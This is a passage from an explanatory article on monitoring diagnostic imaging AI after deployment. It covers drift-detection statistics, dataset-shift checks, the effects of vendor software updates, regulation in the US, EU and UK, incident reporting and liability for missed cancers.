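| Abstentions rise from 5% to 10% | 430 examinations | None |
| Software flags 67.5% of the cancers that readers find, not 90% | 48 cancers, or about 6,000 women | Weeks, for biopsy results |
| Screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, not 8 | 27,000 women | Weeks, for biopsy results |
| Interval cancers rise from 3 to 4 per 1,000 women | 55,000 women | Up to three years, then registration |

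A fall from 90% to 67.5% and a fall from 8 to 6 per 1,000 are both a loss of one quarter. Where radiologists still read every mammogram, the hospital can count the cancers they find that the software did not flag, so it can detect the loss after screening about 6,000 women. Where the software reads alone, nobody can make that comparison and the service has to screen 27,000 women to detect the loss, which is another reason to keep one human reader.

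Interval cancers are the most direct evidence of missed tumours, but this evidence takes the longest to collect. The British programme invites women every three years, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Mirai shows promise for detecting interval breast cancers*, so a woman screened today can have an interval cancer until late 2029. The diagnosis then has to reach a cancer registry, and someone has to link it to her earlier mammogram.

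A service with many years of stable results can treat its old detection rate as known, which roughly halves the number of women required, to about 14,000. Checking more often adds false warnings. A hospital that tests one rate every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false warnings a year if nothing changes, and about 26 if it does this for ten machines.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart deals better with small, lasting changes. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, apply it to imaging software. The chart adds up how far each result exceeds the usual level plus a small allowance, and never lets the total drop below zero. Take a clinic with 200 women a week, a usual recall rate of 4%, an allowance of 1 point and a warning limit of 5 points:

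| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 4.5% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.5% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

In a clinic of this size, one week's figure has to reach almost 7% before it looks unusual, so none of these weeks would stand out on its own. The running total reaches the limit in the fourth week after the rise began. A lower limit would give an earlier warning but also more false alarms.

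### Signs that appear before the diagnoses do

The easiest thing to monitor is the text that an imaging machine stores with every image, including the machine's model, software version and processing settings. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* recorded this information for 498 systems, most of those in the British screening programme. Image processing, dose levels and some components differed between systems, and software versions changed over time. The audit did not measure AI performance, so we can't tell from it which of these differences matter. Still, a daily list of new version numbers would have shown NHS Grampian the upgrade that tripled its software's recall rate.

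A hospital can also compare this month's images and software outputs with those from a period when the system worked well. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* tested both comparisons on mammograms from six scanners, using software that graded breast density and did not look for cancer. With 250 examinations, comparing outputs caught only 25% of the changes in the mix of scanners, while comparing numerical summaries of the images, computed by a separate trained network, caught at least 80%. When the researchers changed the frequency of a diagnosis instead of the scanners, comparing outputs worked better.

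Similar checks on chest X-rays had mixed success. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, examined 239,235 X-rays from an Ontario hospital group, taken before and after Covid-19 arrived. A combined check of images and the software's outputs detected the first wave after a delay, while the software's average AUC hardly changed. In simulated changes, checking outputs alone was nearly as sensitive as the combined check. That was not true in the mammography test, so a hospital would be wise to monitor both images and outputs.

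Sample size limits this approach too. When Kore and colleagues raised the proportion of male patients, they never detected the change with 500 images, and with 4,000 they detected it only once the increase reached 40%. They note that a small provider may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

Disagreements between software and readers are easier for a clinician to interpret. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommends tracking them and gives the example of a rise from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits, which could prompt a targeted review. But the disagreement rate can mislead once readers see the software's output, because if they begin to follow its mistakes, the rate falls and the software appears to have improved. A hospital can avoid this by comparing the software's output with opinions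 that readers recorded before seeing it.

The software may abstain more often because of a new scanner, new kinds of patients or files in the wrong format. A sudden drop in abstentions deserves the same attention, because the software may have begun to answer cases it used to pass to a human. A mammogram that never reaches the software triggers no alarm. The Royal College also advises departments to check that the software processes all the images it should and returns results promptly.

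### Two hospitals with new data, one with worse results

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, January 2026) measured the consequences of confusing a change in the data with a loss of accuracy. The study used a model that compares a small square of a tissue slide with the descriptions "tumour" and "normal" and picks the closer match. Three hospitals with the same type of scanner served as the reference, and two others, each with a different scanner, served as the new sites.

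| | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the images, two common measures | About 25 times the usual variation | About 25 times the usual variation |
| Shift in the images, a third measure | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in AUC | Down by about 0.25 | Up by 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Change in the model's confidence | Down by 0.05 to 0.06 | Up by 0.09 to 0.12 |

Any alarm based on changes in the images would have gone off at both hospitals, and the third measure would have given a stronger signal at the hospital where the model worked well. Switching off the software whenever the images changed would have deprived that hospital of a good tool.

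The confidence measure in the last row can be calculated without any diagnoses. It is twice the average distance between the predicted probability of a tumour and 0.5. A prediction of 0.9 or 0.1 counts as 0.8, and a prediction of 0.53 counts as 0.06. At the first hospital, many predictions had drifted towards 0.5.

The evidence comes from only two hospitals, though. Guan and Zhou split each hospital's images into 20 batches, and all 40 batches fit the pattern, but batches from the same hospital share a scanner and stains, so they are not independent tests. Half of the images also showed tumour, a higher share than in screening.

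Confidence can also rise when the software is missing cancers. On the Philips machine in the Swiss screening programme, ProFound AI gave very low scores to most women, including many with cancer. If the scores are read as probabilities, they are further from 0.5 than those on the other machines, so measured confidence would have been high on the machine where the software missed the most cancers. A fall in confidence is a good reason to investigate, but the software may still be missing cancers when confidence is steady.

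### Working out what kind of shift it is

A jump in the number of high scores can mean that more patients have cancer or that a new scanner makes healthy tissue look suspicious. The right responses differ. The dataset-shift study warns that a correction for disease frequency can badly distort the probabilities if the real cause is the scanner. Its method separates the two in steps:

1. Compare the new images and outputs with a reference set. If neither differs, stop.
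2. Estimate from the software's outputs how common each diagnosis is among the new cases.
3. Resample the reference set so that its diagnoses have the same frequencies.
4. Compare the images again. If the difference has gone, the frequency of disease explains it. If it remains, the images themselves have changed.
5. If the images have changed, compare the outputs again. If adjusting the frequencies removed a difference in the outputs, both kinds of change are present.

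Step 2 relies on output from software that may be malfunctioning, so a hospital should check the estimate against its own biopsy results before changing anything.

Comparing images or scores cannot reveal a change in how a disease is defined, such as the 2021 change to glioblastoma. A hospital needs up-to-date diagnoses to detect one from its records. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that can compare the findings within each diagnosis between periods. In a hospital's brain tumour records, this could show IDH mutations disappearing from the cases called glioblastoma. The software works mainly with tables, and its published examples do not involve cancer. Making one named person responsible for reading new guidelines would be a quicker way to learn of such changes.

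### Choices after an alarm

When a system's performance seems to drop, staff should usually investigate the cause before retraining it. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at the researchers' own hospital that predicts suicidal behaviour. For most of its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one at risk. In February 2021 the number rose to 136 because the hospital had begun to use the model on a much broader group of patients. In the original group the figure was still 22, so the model had not deteriorated and retraining it would have wasted effort.

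While a department investigates, patients may keep getting wrong results. Until it knows the cause, the department can add a second human reader for the affected machine or hide the software's output. The Royal College suggests extra sampling, closer monitoring or temporary suspension, and leaves the trigger levels to each department. Writing these levels down before the first alarm prevents arguments about them during an investigation.

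Recalibration is quick, but it helps only if the software still ranks patients well. Davis and colleagues note that some licences do not permit hospitals to recalibrate or retrain the product. Even with permission, smaller hospitals may have too few cases to recalibrate safely.

Retraining can repair more, but the new system may fail at something the old one could do. More subtly, retraining on recent local cases can reinforce the software's mistakes. If the software misses a cancer on a mammogram and nobody recalls the woman, the record lists her as healthy, perhaps for years. A network retrained on that record learns to classify similar cancers as healthy with more confidence. Davis and colleagues count such biased feedback among the unsolved problems of updating. Longer follow-up limits the bias but means training on older images.

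A hospital can also restrict the software to the machines or patients it works for, as the Swiss researchers proposed for mammography. Staff then need to know which patients are excluded. The Royal College gives a hypothetical example in which software moves urgent head scans to the top of the radiologist's list but is not approved for children. A radiographer sees bleeding in a child's brain but says nothing, assuming the software will prioritise the scan, and the report comes hours late. The hospital in the example then keeps the software for adults and puts every child's head scan at the top of the list.

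Switching off a system ends its benefits as well as its errors. If the results of the Swedish MASAI trial held elsewhere, a programme screening 100,000 women a year would find about 140 fewer cancers at screening each year after switching off. Its radiologists would also have nearly 80% more reading to do, because they would lose the 44% saving seen in the trial. A service that has let readers go because of that saving may be unable to switch the system off, even if its safety policy requires it. Services should therefore plan in advance who would read the mammograms if the system had to be switched off at short notice.

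I would suspend a system quickly if there is evidence that it is missing cancers, but I would not rush to retrain it. If the problem is too many false alarms, there is usually time to find the cause before deciding whether to suspend it.

### When the maker updates the software

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The product scores examinations from 1 to 10. Counting only cancers found at screening, the AUC rose from 0.949 to 0.976, so the update was an improvement overall. It did not improve every result:

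| | Top score, old version | Top score, new version | Gained the top score | Lost it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 cancers found at screening | 642 | 689 | 58 | 11 |
| 200 interval cancers | 90 | 89 | 23 | 24 |

Both radiologists had considered 3 of the 11 cancers in the last column at least moderately suspicious. The totals for interval cancers hardly changed, but almost a quarter of the women with these cancers moved into or out of the top group. The new version also gave the top score to 642 more examinations overall, which would mean about 5% more work for a service that sends such cases to a second reader. All the mammograms came from one model of Siemens machine, so the result may not hold on other equipment.

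According to Larsen and colleagues, the MASAI trial used version 1.7 of the AI software. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's interval cancer results appeared in 2026. A hospital that buys the product because of the trial may well receive a version the trial did not test. The newer version is probably better, but that is an inference from stored images.

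Britain already has a way to check a new version of an AI system quickly. Its screening programme tests human readers every year on difficult mammograms with confirmed diagnoses, in a scheme called PERFORMS. In *Keeping AI on track* (2025), Taib and colleagues ran two versions of Lunit Insight MMG on 600 of these cases. The AUC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, not a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 87.4% for the old version and 88.2% for the new one, compared with 79.0% for human readers, who may recall more women in a test than they would in a clinic.

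Testing an updated system on old images with known diagnoses gives an answer without years of follow-up, but it cannot show how the new version handles images from this year's X-ray software. A hospital therefore needs two comparisons. Running both versions on one fixed set of images shows what the update changed, and running one version on old and new images shows the effect of changes outside the system. The hospital should also look at the individual cases where the result changed between versions, because an average can hide losses on some cases behind gains on others.

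Updates can also affect measurements. The Royal College describes an audit comparing two versions of software that measures lung nodules, without naming the hospital or the product. The versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up. A nodule measured before and after such an update may therefore seem to have grown when only the software has changed. Measuring both scans with the same version avoids this.

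Public files may contain little evidence about an update. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* lists how makers tested successive versions of products sold in the United States. Transpara 1.6 was tested with 18 radiologists reading 240 images, but for version 1.7 the paper lists a test of the software alone and gives no figures for sensitivity, specificity or AUC.

### The rules as of October 2026

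In the United States, a maker normally needs new FDA clearance for a significant change to a device. Alternatively, it can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. The agency issued its final recommendations for AI software in December 2024, according to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024). The paper identifies two conditions central to both the American and the European rules: a description of how the maker collects data and retrains the system, and monitoring of quality in real use.

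The FDA followed in January 2025 with draft guidance on the whole life of an AI device, from design to maintenance. Such guidance is not legally binding. Under a change plan, a product can change while its clearance stays the same, so a hospital's purchase contract should require notice of every new version.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation covers diagnostic software and requires the maker to monitor it after sale. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most diagnostic AI. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is meant for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Hospitals will then also have duties, including human oversight and monitoring.

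Waiting until 2028 would be a mistake, because the device rules already apply and patients are already exposed. AuntMinnieEurope's *EU AI Act brings radiology AI oversight into daily practice* reports that 48% of European radiology departments used clinical AI in a 2024 survey. It also describes an opinion paper that calls for documented audits and lists the obstacles: no standard definition of an audit, little statistical expertise outside academic centres, and few databases that link AI output to patient outcomes. The shortage of linked databases is the most serious obstacle, because without that link nobody can count missed cancers.

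Britain regulates diagnostic software as a medical device and has no separate AI law for it. Makers must monitor their products after sale, and recent regulations for Great Britain have strengthened that duty. Since October 2024, radiation safety rules have also required providers to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays, CT scans and similar images. It must record the company, the product, the current version and the years in which the hospital installed the product and that version. The Royal College advises including other AI devices. The inventory allows a hospital to work out later which patients a faulty version assessed.

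### Who reports an error, and who answers for it

The Royal College tells British departments to report adverse incidents to the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, through its Yellow Card website or another reporting tool, whether or not the supplier is involved. Incidents include events that affected someone's diagnosis or almost caused an injury. Nobody has to prove first that the software caused the incident. Manufacturers have a separate legal duty to report.

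Under American device-reporting rules, makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. Hospitals must report device-related deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. Individual doctors can report voluntarily. The EU's device regulation puts the main duty on makers, who must report serious incidents to the national authorities. Member states must encourage staff and patients to report too, and some countries also oblige hospitals to do so.

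These rules suit equipment faults, such as a broken pump, better than missed tumours. Google's mammography software failed to flag 46% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within 39 months, and many of those were probably invisible when the mammogram was taken. Reporting every miss would make the useful reports hard to find. A reasonable local rule is to report a missed cancer if it is clearly visible on the image in hindsight and the lack of a flag may have influenced the reader, or if several misses come from the same machine or version. The department should save the image, output, threshold and version number at once, because an update may make the error impossible to reproduce.

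When software assists in a diagnosis, the clinician remains responsible for the diagnosis and for taking the patient's symptoms seriously. The hospital is responsible for where it uses the product and how it monitors it, and the maker for providing a safe device, honest instructions and warnings about known faults. National law determines how a court would divide the compensation between them. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product. It covers products sold from 9 December 2026, once member states have put it into national law, and a maker can be liable for a defect that its own update introduced.

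Suppose an update makes the software give lower scores to images from one type of mammography machine. The maker knows but does not warn its customers. The hospital has no record of the new version and never checks its results. A radiologist then sees a woman with a new, hard lump and cancels her ultrasound because the software flagged nothing. The maker, the hospital and the radiologist have all failed her, and any one of them could have prevented the harm. But the hospital's licence may not have allowed it to change the threshold or return to the old version. The hospital should negotiate those rights, along with access to its own scores, before it signs, so that it can monitor the software and act on what it finds.
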